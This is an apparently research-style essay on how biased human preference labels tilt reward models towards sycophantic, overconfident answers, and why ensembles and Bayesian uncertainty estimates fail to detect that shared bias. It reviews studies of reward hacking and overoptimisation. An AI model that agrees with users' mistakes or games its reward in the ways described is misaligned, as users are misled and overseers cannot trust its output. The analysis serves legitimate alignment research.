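Model size is a bigger obstacle, because the 2012 theorem lets the number of observations grow while the number of parameters stays fixed, whereas large reward models have far more parameters than comparisons. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar concentration result for models with infinitely many parameters, but it too requires conditions that are hard to check for a large network. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition, that the prior puts some weight near the closest distribution, isn't enough. A developer can therefore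 use the theorems to predict which way more labels will push the posterior, but not how confident a particular network will be after 40,000 comparisons.

Approximating the posterior doesn't avoid the problem. Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, so developers often use variational Bayes, which fits a simpler distribution in place of the posterior. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei prove that this simpler distribution also centres on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the process that generated the data.

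The posterior of a wrong model can also have the wrong width, even as a measure of uncertainty about θ*. Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the model's 95% interval contains θ* only about 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is below 1, the interval is too wide.

Correlation among raters also makes a reward model overconfident, because the usual calculation treats every label as independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who each supply one label and work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If the correlation within a group is 0.1, the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. That correlation is assumed, since nobody has measured it directly for preference raters. For the lavender pair, it would raise the standard error from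 0.07 to 0.33 and put the correct margin 4.6 standard errors from the estimate instead of 21. The larger standard error better reflects how little the votes establish, but it still rules out the correct margin.

### Mixed pairs and the tilt towards agreement

The lavender example uses one fixed b, but real raters may reward a cue strongly on some pairs and punish it on others. Shapira and colleagues analyze this case with agreement as the cue. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Only a mixed pair, with one response of each kind, can raise one group's average score relative to the other's.

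For each mixed pair, let p be the probability that raters pick the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues define the bias on a prompt as

B = average of log(p / (1 − p)) over the mixed pairs.

They prove that if some Bradley-Terry score can reproduce all the raters' choice probabilities, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if B is positive. Each log-odds equals the reward margin on its pair, so their average is the gap between the two groups' average rewards. In the lavender example, every pair of that kind has log-odds of 1.0, so the gap is 1.0.

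B can be negative even when agreeing responses win most of their comparisons with corrections. Suppose that 80% of the agreeing responses beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so crude that they win only 2% of the time. The agreeing responses win 56% of mixed comparisons overall. But the heavy defeats count for more in log-odds, so B is about −0.1 and the average reward slightly favours correction. A developer who checks for flattery by counting wins could therefore get the direction of the average reward wrong.

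When no score reproduces the votes exactly, the gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities, both the raters' and the model's, lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. The reward is guaranteed to tilt towards agreement when B is larger than the subtracted term. When B is smaller, the reward could tilt either way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

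These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn from them. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty about how raters would vote on these pairs, so it is both biased and completely confident.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrections did on the rest. The experiment doesn't show whether the raters caused the higher rewards for endorsements. A reward model might favour a false answer because raters favoured agreement when labelling its training data, or because it can't identify the correct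 answer to a trivia question.

### How optimisation enlarges the tilt

Developers then optimise a language model against the tilted reward. In the usual objective, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, the ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β).

Optimisation multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(margin / β). Suppose that the starting model gives the careful and firm lavender answers equally often and gives no others. With β = 1, the firm answer's share rises to 73%, the same as its share of the raters' votes. A weaker penalty turns this majority preference into near-uniform behaviour: the share rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and exceeds 99.99% with β = 0.1. If the reward had the right margin of −0.5, β = 0.5 would instead cut the firm answer's share to 27%.

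Real models can give many answers, so whether optimisation makes agreement more common depends on the whole distribution of rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that it does so exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(r / β) among the starting model's answers. Under gentle optimisation (large β), agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong optimisation (small β), rare high-scoring answers can outweigh the difference in averages. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0, agreement becomes more common at β = 5 but less common at β = 1.

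The change also depends on how often the starting model endorses the false claim. For a given difference between the two groups' exponential rewards, the change is proportional to the share of agreeing answers times the share of corrections. If the model almost never endorses the claim, optimisation therefore increases endorsements only slightly, unless the few endorsements score very highly.

Best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Suppose that one in ten of a model's answers is firm but wrong, and that each of these outscores every careful answer. The best of 16 samples is then a firm wrong answer 81% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also tested this kind of selection. They divided prompts by whether the reward tilted towards agreeing with the user's mistake or correcting it, then increased the number of samples. Agreement became more frequent in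 the first group and less frequent in the second. The result is more convincing because they had measured the tilt on a different model's responses, so it predicted behaviour on answers it wasn't computed from.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a much smaller bias through the same stages. In their earlier example, a three-point shift in preference moves the reward margin by about 0.12 if the reward model fits the shift exactly. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / β), which is about 3.3 when β = 0.1. If there were only two candidate answers, this would raise the favoured one from half of the model's output to 77%. They chose the size of the shift to illustrate the arithmetic and did not measure it, and they point out that a reward model fitted to many pairs at once may not match each one exactly.

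Repeated rounds of training could entrench a bias further, because the optimised model writes the answers that raters compare next. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study this kind of loop in *Epistemic Traps*, using a theory from economics in which an agent's choices determine what data it sees and the data shape its beliefs. They argue that flattery can persist when the feedback is biased and the agent has an oversimplified model of human preferences, such as one that equates approval with accuracy. The central theorem assumes a Bayesian learner whose actions become optimal given its beliefs, and it is unclear how closely a language model in training fits that description. Whether or not the theory applies, once nearly all of a model's answers are firm, new comparisons will rarely pair a firm answer with a careful one, so even unbiased raters would have few chances to correct the reward.

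### What weakens the mechanism

Raters' biases may oppose each other. Suppose half the raters reward assertiveness with b = 1 and half dislike it just as strongly, with b = −1. In the lavender example, 73% of the raters who like assertiveness pick the firm answer, but only 12% of those who dislike it. The average is 43%, which gives a margin of −0.30. This is closer to zero than the correct margin of −0.5 but has the same sign, so opposing biases act much like random noise. The firm answer would win a majority only if more than 62% of the raters liked assertiveness. If the other raters were neutral, 35% would be enough.

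A developer can't count on voters' biases to cancel out. The voters in Chatbot Arena leaned strongly towards agreeing with users' invalid claims about morals and relationships, so their biases didn't cancel.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person holds the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Independent raters would hold varied beliefs, and some would recognise the mistake. Using them should reduce the bias that comes from raters favouring their own opinions, but not the bias that comes from a general liking for supportive replies.

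The mechanism is also weaker when the training data contain few conflict pairs, but only if those pairs are very scarce. If just 1% of 10,000 comparisons resemble the lavender pair, the model still has 100 of them, and the correct margin is almost 7 standard errors away. By the same rough formula, the correct margin would be within two standard errors only if there were nine or fewer such pairs.

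With no conflict pairs at all, the votes leave the reward on such pairs undetermined. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer leads by 0.5 in quality and also by 1.5 in assertiveness. With b = 1, raters prefer it 88% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.0. Many combinations of weights produce that margin, including these:

| Weight on quality | Weight on assertiveness | Margin on the training pairs | Margin for the firm answer on the lavender pair |
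|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

All three fit the training votes equally well but differ on the lavender pair. A posterior that covered all of them would give that pair high epistemic uncertainty, a useful warning. But tone is easier to pick up from text than whether old lavender wood regrows, so training may tend towards the bottom row. Several reward models trained in the same way could then all score the firm answer higher by a similar margin, and an ensemble of them would show little disagreement.

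## What ensembles and Bayesian estimates measure, and what they miss

Most uncertainty estimates for reward models vary something, such as the random seed or the sample of comparisons, and measure how much the scores change. They can detect an error only if the error changes too. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 votes on pairs like the lavender pair, and raters pick the firm answer 73% of the time. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 1.0 in favour of the firm answer, although the correct margin is −0.5. An estimate will miss this error unless the thing it varies can move the margin away from 1.0.

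### What each method varies

In the simplest ensemble, developers fine-tune several complete reward models from the same language model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Jiménez and colleagues call the resulting variation procedural uncertainty, and it would remain even with unlimited data. There should be little of it on the lavender pair, because every member minimises the same loss on the same votes. Five members might give margins of 0.95, 0.97, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.06, which have a standard deviation of 0.04.

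Developers can also train each member on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the full set of comparisons. Such a sample omits about 37% of the comparisons on average and repeats others, so the members' disagreement reflects how much the scores depend on which comparisons happened to be collected. On the lavender pair, the members' margins would scatter around 1.0, varying by about the standard errors given earlier. Even with only 100 votes, a sample in which the careful answer won a majority would be more than five standard deviations from the average.

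Each ensemble member can also start from a different pretrained language model, which takes more compute but may lead the members to represent the text differently. This can matter when the comparisons don't determine which feature to reward, but thousands of votes on conflict pairs do. Even a member whose pretraining covered lavender in detail would still minimize its loss by predicting 73%.

Training several large models is expensive, so developers often train several small heads on one language model instead. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles of these heads, which are small neural networks that each turn the same frozen representation of the text into a score. The training loss includes a penalty for moving far from the random starting values, which keeps the heads diverse. A second penalty keeps the scores near zero. Without it, two heads could give every pair the same margin but differ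 by five points on every score, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The ensemble would then appear to disagree about every answer. On the lavender pair, thousands of votes outweigh the pull towards the starting values. The frozen representation also limits the heads. If it encodes an answer's tone but not whether its claim about old wood is correct, every head has to score the answer by its tone.

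Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the language model, let each ensemble member adjust the representation as well, but all members still start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same votes. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single model and switches off random parts of its representation to measure how much the score changes. The amount of change depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses, so it doesn't necessarily vanish as votes accumulate, but it is still a spread around roughly the same biased margin.

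A Laplace approximation also needs only one reward model. In the version that *RewardUQ* examines, the score is a weighted sum of the features in the frozen representation. The method finds the best weights and then approximates the posterior around them with a normal distribution, which is narrow where the loss curves sharply. The curvature is

H = (sum over comparisons of w × d dᵀ) + λI,

where d is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ is the strength of the prior. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The standard deviation of the margin on a new pair with feature difference d* is then √(d*ᵀ H⁻¹ d*).

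To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves out w. The uncertainty then doesn't depend on the labels. If every rater had picked the other answer, each d would become −d, but d dᵀ, and therefore H, would stay the same. The reward model would make the opposite recommendations with the same confidence. The uncertainty reflects only how well the comparisons covered the relevant features. Putting w back in makes the estimate depend on how lopsided the model's predicted votes are, but still not on which answer is better. After 10,000 votes on pairs like the lavender pair, the standard deviation of the margin is about 0.01 without w and 0.02 with it.

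Some reward models output a spread with each score. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a head that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for several attributes of an answer, such as its helpfulness and coherence. It learns from numerical ratings instead of picks. One of their two training methods adjusts the predicted distribution to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. If nearly all raters give the firm lavender answer high marks, the head learns a high mean and a small spread. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three such models with different seeds, initial heads and batches of data, and take the largest difference between their scores. Because all three start from the same existing reward model, they can also inherit any bias it had already learned.

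The problem is worst for developers who use the reward margin to measure confidence, because the bias adds to the margin. On the lavender pair, unbiased votes would have made the reward model 62% confident in the right answer, but the biased votes make it 73% confident in the wrong one. Doubling the bias would raise the margin to 2.5 and the confidence to 92%.

### The part of the error that members share

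Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that averaging removes from those that it leaves in place. Let an error be the difference between a member's score and the answer's real quality, with all members scoring on a common scale. In the simplest version of their model, member j's error on an answer is

e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the same for all members and u_j is that member's own. Both average zero across the possible answers to a prompt, and the formulas below assume that c and all the u's are independent. With J members,

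error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1) / J × Var(u).

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the ensemble members' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean from each score cancels the part all members share, so that part doesn't affect the disagreement.

If a bias towards assertive answers were the only shared error, c would be b times the difference between an answer's assertiveness and the average. If b = 1 and assertiveness has a variance of 1, Var(c) is 1. Suppose Var(u) is 0.25.

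| Members | Error variance of the average score | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A developer who used the disagreement among five members to estimate the error variance would get 0.20, when it is actually 1.05. Adding members makes the disagreement a better estimate of Var(u), the part of the error variance that averaging has already nearly eliminated. In this example, the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. By Afrin and Shihab's formula for the effective size of an ensemble, J / (1 + (J − 1) × correlation), the five members are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

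An ensemble with lower disagreement can even have higher risk. If five members each have the same error variance as those in the previous ensemble, 1.25, but their errors are independent, their expected disagreement is 1.00, which is five times as high. The error variance of their average score is only 0.25. Choosing the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

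Optimisation makes the error that ensemble members share more harmful, because it selects answers whose scores are much too high. If the errors are normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring of K answers overstates the quality of the chosen answer by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the average score. The bound excludes any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, since it cannot change which answer scores highest. For the best of 16 answers, the bound is 2.41 with five members and 2.36 with a hundred, but it would be 1.18 with five members whose errors were independent.

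### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can find the shared error without further assumptions. This includes statistics based on correlations between ensemble members or on the shape of their score distributions. The proof takes four steps.

1. Write each member's score for an answer as its quality plus that member's error, q + e_j. If a member also has a constant offset on the prompt, leave it unchanged throughout.
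2. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the possible answers to the prompt. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every member's error.
3. The new score is (q + h) + (e_j − h), which equals q + e_j. Every member therefore gives every answer the same score as before.
4. Any statistic computed from the scores is also the same as before, including the disagreement. But the shared error has changed by h, so no such statistic can tell the two cases apart.

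Requiring h to average zero only keeps the errors centred. The lavender pair is an example, assuming the two answers are the only candidates and ignoring the ensemble members' own errors.

| | Careful answer | Firm answer |
|---|---|---|
| **If the careful answer is better** | | |
| Quality | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shared error | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Score | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| **If the firm answer is better** | | |
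| Quality | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Score | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Here h is −0.75 for the careful answer and +0.75 for the firm one. An ensemble with a large bias and an ensemble with none produce identical scores, and adding each member's own error to both cases wouldn't change that. The votes had the same ambiguity, so training more models on them doesn't resolve it.

One of the two ways around the proof is to assume a particular structure for the errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a method called CARE, which models quality and shared confounding factors as separate hidden variables and can recover quality without reference labels if its assumptions hold. Those assumptions have to be justified by something other than the scores.

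The other is to use an outside measure of quality, such as expert ratings. Afrin and Shihab show that errors in these ratings can look like a fault in the ensemble. Suppose the experts' ratings are right on average but have an error variance of 0.5, unrelated to the members' errors. When a developer subtracts the ratings from the scores, the same expert error enters every member's apparent error. In the example with five members, the error variance of the average score then appears to be 1.55 instead of 1.05, while the disagreement stays at 0.20. A second set of ratings removes this distortion if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, because the developer can then use the covariance between the two sets of apparent errors. If the experts share the raters' bias, however, part of the members' shared error cancels out and the ensemble looks better than it is.

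### Distance from the votes and distance from the truth

Jiménez and colleagues criticise epistemic estimates more generally for leaving out bias. If data collection and training were repeated many times, the expected error of a prediction, apart from label noise, would consist of variance, which is how much the predictions scatter around their average, and bias, which is how far that average lies from the label distribution. Epistemic uncertainty should cover both, but ensembles and posteriors estimate it only from the spread of their predictions. Including the bias would require knowing the true label distribution, which is what the model is trained to learn.

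Ensembles and Bayesian estimates usually miss part of the variance too. An ensemble that varies only the seed doesn't measure how the scores would change with a new dataset. The bootstrap approximates that change, but from a single dataset, and a Laplace approximation often covers only the region around one solution. Jiménez and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem where they could generate fresh data, training several models on each of 20 datasets. The spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble was smaller than the variation across all these models.

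In the same problem, part of the curve that the models had to learn oscillated rapidly, with almost no noise in the data. The ensemble members smoothed over the oscillations in similar ways, so their epistemic estimate was low there and did not reveal their shared bias. Their aleatoric estimate was too high because training treated their misfit as noise in the data.

Something similar can happen with preferences. Suppose that regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, holds the lavender margin at 0.5 instead of 1.0 in every member. Every member then predicts that 62% of raters will pick the firm answer, when 73% do. The epistemic estimate is zero, and the aleatoric estimate is 0.235 instead of 0.197 because the prediction is closer to an even split. With preference labels, the aleatoric estimate can also be too low, as it would be if every member predicted 95%.

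Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, through held-out data or domain expertise. For a reward model, these two checks detect different errors. Held-out votes from the same raters would show that the model should have predicted 73% instead of 62%. A horticulturist would point out that the firm answer is worse and that unbiased judges would pick it only 38% of the time.

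The model's prediction is 11 percentage points from the votes, and the votes are 35 points from what unbiased judges would choose. The bias-variance argument concerns only the first gap. Better training can close that gap, but here closing it moves the prediction from 24 to 35 points away from what unbiased judges would choose.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, responds to Jiménez and colleagues with a condition under which a developer can trust an epistemic estimate. Group together the inputs on which an ensemble makes the same set of predictions. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of positive labels equals the average prediction. For each group,

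members' average squared error = (label share − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions,

where the errors are distances from the label share. When the ensemble is calibrated, the squared difference is zero, so the variance that it reports equals the squared error that its members actually make.

Hoarau also proves an impossibility theorem showing that the spread of a calibrated ensemble's predictions adds no information about the label beyond their average. Suppose that on one group of pairs every member predicts 73% for the firmer answer, while on another group half the members predict 56% and half predict 90%. The average is 73% in both groups, so if the ensemble is calibrated, raters pick the firmer answer 73% of the time in both.

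Hoarau sees the two papers as complementary. A complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty may be out of reach, as Jiménez and colleagues argue, but a calibrated model can still be trusted locally, for each kind of prediction. This local trust is limited because calibration concerns the average within a group, so predictions that are too high for some pairs can cancel predictions that are too low for others. Calibration also depends on how well the model suits the data. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simple artificial data where a straight line separated the classes well, but poorly calibrated on more complex images. The Laplace reward model above is similar because it fits a logistic regression to differences between features, so its calibration will depend on how well a weighted sum of those features describes the votes.

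Like the scoring in *RewardUQ*, Hoarau's test treats the supplied labels as correct. An ensemble whose members all predict 73% for the lavender pair passes if the labels come from the biased raters. With labels from unbiased judges, the squared error would be about 0.12 but the reported variance would still be zero, so the ensemble would fail. The test can therefore expose a shared bias only if the test labels come from people who don't have it.

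### When bias leaves a trace

Despite these results, uncertainty could still be high on some mislabelled pairs. Hoarau's theorem shows that the spread of a calibrated ensemble adds nothing to a forecast of the votes, but the spread could still be higher on pairs where the votes are wrong. The identification limit means that scores alone can't establish a shared error, but disagreement might help a developer who already suspects a bias find the affected pairs.

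Such disagreement could help even if it came from only a few members. Hahami and colleagues derive a general formula for a cautious reward, −β log(average of exp(−r / β)), where the average is over the members' scores r and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose eight of ten members score a bad answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The plain average is 1.4, but the cautious reward is 0.43 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. If all ten members score the answer at 2, the cautious reward is 2 at every β. In practice, then, we need to know when some members would escape the bias.

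Raters may differ in how biased they are. Suppose half reward assertiveness with b = 1 and the other half are neutral. The firm lavender answer then gets 73% of the biased raters' votes and 38% of the neutral raters' votes, or 55% overall. The majority is still wrong, but the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.197 to 0.247, close to its maximum of 0.25. Lou and colleagues' approach would register the disagreement in a similar way, since they treat differences between raters as part of the spread that each model should learn. But two equally good condolence letters would also split the votes, so a developer can't tell from the aleatoric estimate whether raters disagree because some are biased or because the choice is close. To find out, they would need to know who cast each vote and whether the same people also preferred the firmer answer on other questions.

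An epistemic estimate might reflect the differences between raters if each ensemble member learned from different people. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't do this because it resamples comparisons, not raters. If each member learned from ten raters drawn at random from this mixed population, and each rater labelled many pairs, some members would learn from mostly biased raters and others from mostly neutral ones. Their margins on the lavender pair would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. With 1,000 raters per member, the mix would be nearly the same every time, and the standard deviation would fall to about 0.02. The average margin would favour the firm answer in both cases. If all the raters had the same bias, drawing different raters would make no difference.

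Bias can also show up as ensemble disagreement when quality and the cue coincide in the training data, as in the earlier example where the better answer was always more assertive. If three ensemble members learned the three sets of weights in that example, they would agree on every training pair, but their margins on the lavender pair would have a standard deviation of about 2.1. This disagreement disappears if they all learn to rely on tone.

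A Laplace approximation calculates which combinations of features the data left untested, so it doesn't depend on ensemble members happening to diverge. With 10,000 of these training pairs, quality and assertiveness as the two features, and λ = 1, the formula without w gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.01 on a training pair and 0.95 on the lavender pair. The best estimate for the lavender pair favours the firm answer by about 1.6, so a range of two standard deviations includes zero, which correctly shows that the model can't determine which answer is better.

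This warning can easily disappear. With a stronger prior (λ = 10), the standard deviation on the lavender pair is only 0.30 and the range no longer includes zero. If the representation encodes assertiveness but not quality, the lavender pair looks just like a training pair and the standard deviation is 0.01. Adding 100 conflict pairs to the training data reduces the standard deviation from 0.95 to 0.10, whether biased raters or horticulturists labelled them, because the formula doesn't use the labels. The warning also reflects missing comparisons rather than bias, so it would be just as strong if the raters were unbiased and assertive answers really were better.

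Finally, ensemble members may respond to a cue differently if they start from different pretrained models. One language model might represent facts about plants well enough for its reward model to learn to prefer correct advice, while another might represent little except style. The two reward models would then agree on most pairs but disagree when a firm answer was wrong. However, reward models built on different pretrained models can still share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a study of more than 350 language models whose mistakes were substantially correlated, even across architectures and providers.

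Pretraining ensemble members differently is also most useful when more than one reward function fits the labels. If conflict pairs are rare, a member whose pretraining covered lavender can fit the votes by rewarding correct advice. But if conflict pairs are common and most raters pick the firm answer, that member must also reward firmness to predict the votes. Its pretraining on lavender may even help it predict them more accurately, because it can learn how large an error raters will overlook in an answer that sounds confident.

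## What tests of reward-model uncertainty have shown

Researchers usually test an uncertainty estimate by checking whether it is high where the reward model is wrong. This requires a standard for what is right, and the choice of standard determines whether the test could reveal the effect of biased labels. The table shows how different standards would grade an ensemble that confidently prefers the firm lavender answer because most raters did.

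| What counts as truth | Grade for preferring the firm answer |
|---|---|
| Held-out labels from the same raters | Right, because those raters prefer it too |
| A larger reward model trained on the same raters' labels | Probably right, because it learns the same preference |
| Synthetic labels | Wrong, if the experimenters fixed the true ranking first and then biased the labels |
| Relabels by a language model | Wrong, if the language model knows about lavender and ignores tone |
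| An exact answer that a program can check | Wrong, but questions about pruning rarely have one |
| Relabels by experts | Wrong, unless the experts share the bias |

Most published tests use standards from the upper half of the table.

### The raters' own votes

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested an ensemble of reward models on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To make each member, they copied a pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the whole network on its own random half of the comparisons.

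The first test used the ensemble for active learning. The procedure drew 16 comparisons at random, obtained the human label for the one that looked most informative, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most. Another chose the comparison for which a single model's prediction was closest to fifty-fifty, and a third picked a member at random and followed its scores. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing comparisons at random.

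Active learning could fail even with good uncertainty estimates if all the comparisons were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving also tested the estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and measured how far each ensemble's prediction for each pair was from the first model's. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two random pairs, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

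The same kind of reward model was well calibrated overall. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, raters chose that summary roughly 70% of the time. A developer who checked only calibration would have missed that disagreement among the ensemble's members poorly predicted where the model was wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They also think an ensemble of thousands might do better.

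The experiment could not have revealed a bias in the labels, because the reward model used as ground truth had learned from the same raters. Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that the ensemble's uncertainty tracked its departures from the raters' votes. The ensemble did poorly even at this easier task.

### A larger reward model as the truth

Overoptimisation occurs when a language model's answers keep gaining reward but get worse by the true standard. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles prevent it. Their true standard was a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, differing only in random seed, on these labels. They used two versions of the data, one in which every label matched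 the gold model's scores and one in which 25% of the labels were wrong.

They combined the members' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the last two, more cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were wrong. The plain average overoptimised with the partly wrong labels. All three rules beat the typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the partly wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and a small KL penalty removed the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

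These results are good evidence that disagreement can be useful when labels contain errors. But Coste and colleagues added wrong labels to imitate ordinary disagreement among annotators, not a shared liking for some feature, and the same error rate can have very different effects depending on where the errors fall. Suppose that 25% of all labels are wrong and that conflict pairs make up 30% of the data. If the errors are spread evenly, 75% of the conflict pairs still have the right label, and every member can learn the right ranking. If all the errors fall on conflict pairs, 83% of those pairs are mislabelled, and every member learns to prefer the cue. The cautious rules would then have little disagreement to penalise.

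The gold model had learned from human preferences, so any bias those people shared counted as quality in the experiment. The set-up could still test for label bias if experimenters swapped the gold model's labels only where the worse answer is longer, for example, and then checked whether the ensemble's disagreement rises on those pairs.

### Errors that every ensemble member rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and also made the ensemble members differ from an earlier stage, pretraining. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit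 posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries factually consistent with their source. For the third task, the reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out labels. At the middle size, their accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both the Reddit summaries and the helpful replies. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, and they overrated each other's choices. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

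Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five, using a still larger T5 reward model as the judge. On the Reddit task, they used best-of-n sampling to select summaries and measured how often these beat summaries from the starting model. With the largest reward models tested as ensemble members, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an average over five fine-tuning seeds and 90% for an average over five pretraining seeds. The pretraining ensemble therefore failed about a third less often than the single model (10% versus 14.7%). In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores fell as optimisation went further with single reward models and many of the fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, this happened only at the smallest model size.

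The T5 judge was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those labels, prompting it to choose the better answer. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's had. They conclude that a judge can overestimate performance when it learned from the same preference data. This is one of the few direct signs of how much can be missed when the judge and the reward models share training labels, though PaLM 2 may also be biased towards certain styles.

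They then looked for ways in which the optimised answers had drifted far from anything in the training data, and found five, all with the middle-sized reward models.

| Task | Change after reinforcement learning | Pattern in the human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | About half became lists | None visible: about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
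| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the post's wording doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter | Not applicable |
| Factual summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers | Not applicable |

Ensembling prevented none of these changes. Length and copying are the most relevant to label bias, because the raters slightly favoured both and optimisation greatly amplified that preference. Some of the extra copying may come from the extra length, since a longer summary has more room to overlap with the post. The labels show no preference for lists, so the lists need another explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation can push answers so far from the training data that all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, an ensemble can fail to detect unfamiliar answers as well as biased labels.

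Nobody relabelled the Reddit comparisons, so the slight preference for longer summaries may have been justified. There is a clearer precedent for labellers favouring copied text. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The developers blamed hurried labellers, who had treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If they were right, this was a systematic label bias, although in a different dataset.

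The evidence that the members agreed is also indirect. Eisenstein and colleagues optimised a separate language model against each member and another against the ensemble's average, and the outputs drifted in similar ways. Their plots show this drift but not how far the members' scores differed on the final outputs. The share of outputs with lists rose to about half with three of the five members and with the average. The other two members apparently rewarded lists less. A rule that penalises disagreement might have used this difference, but the average is the only ensemble rule plotted.

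Eisenstein and colleagues' results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues. Human labels may explain the difference, but so may the training setup. Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the reward over the course of training. Both experiments used reward models that are small by current standards.

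### Pairs that divided the annotators

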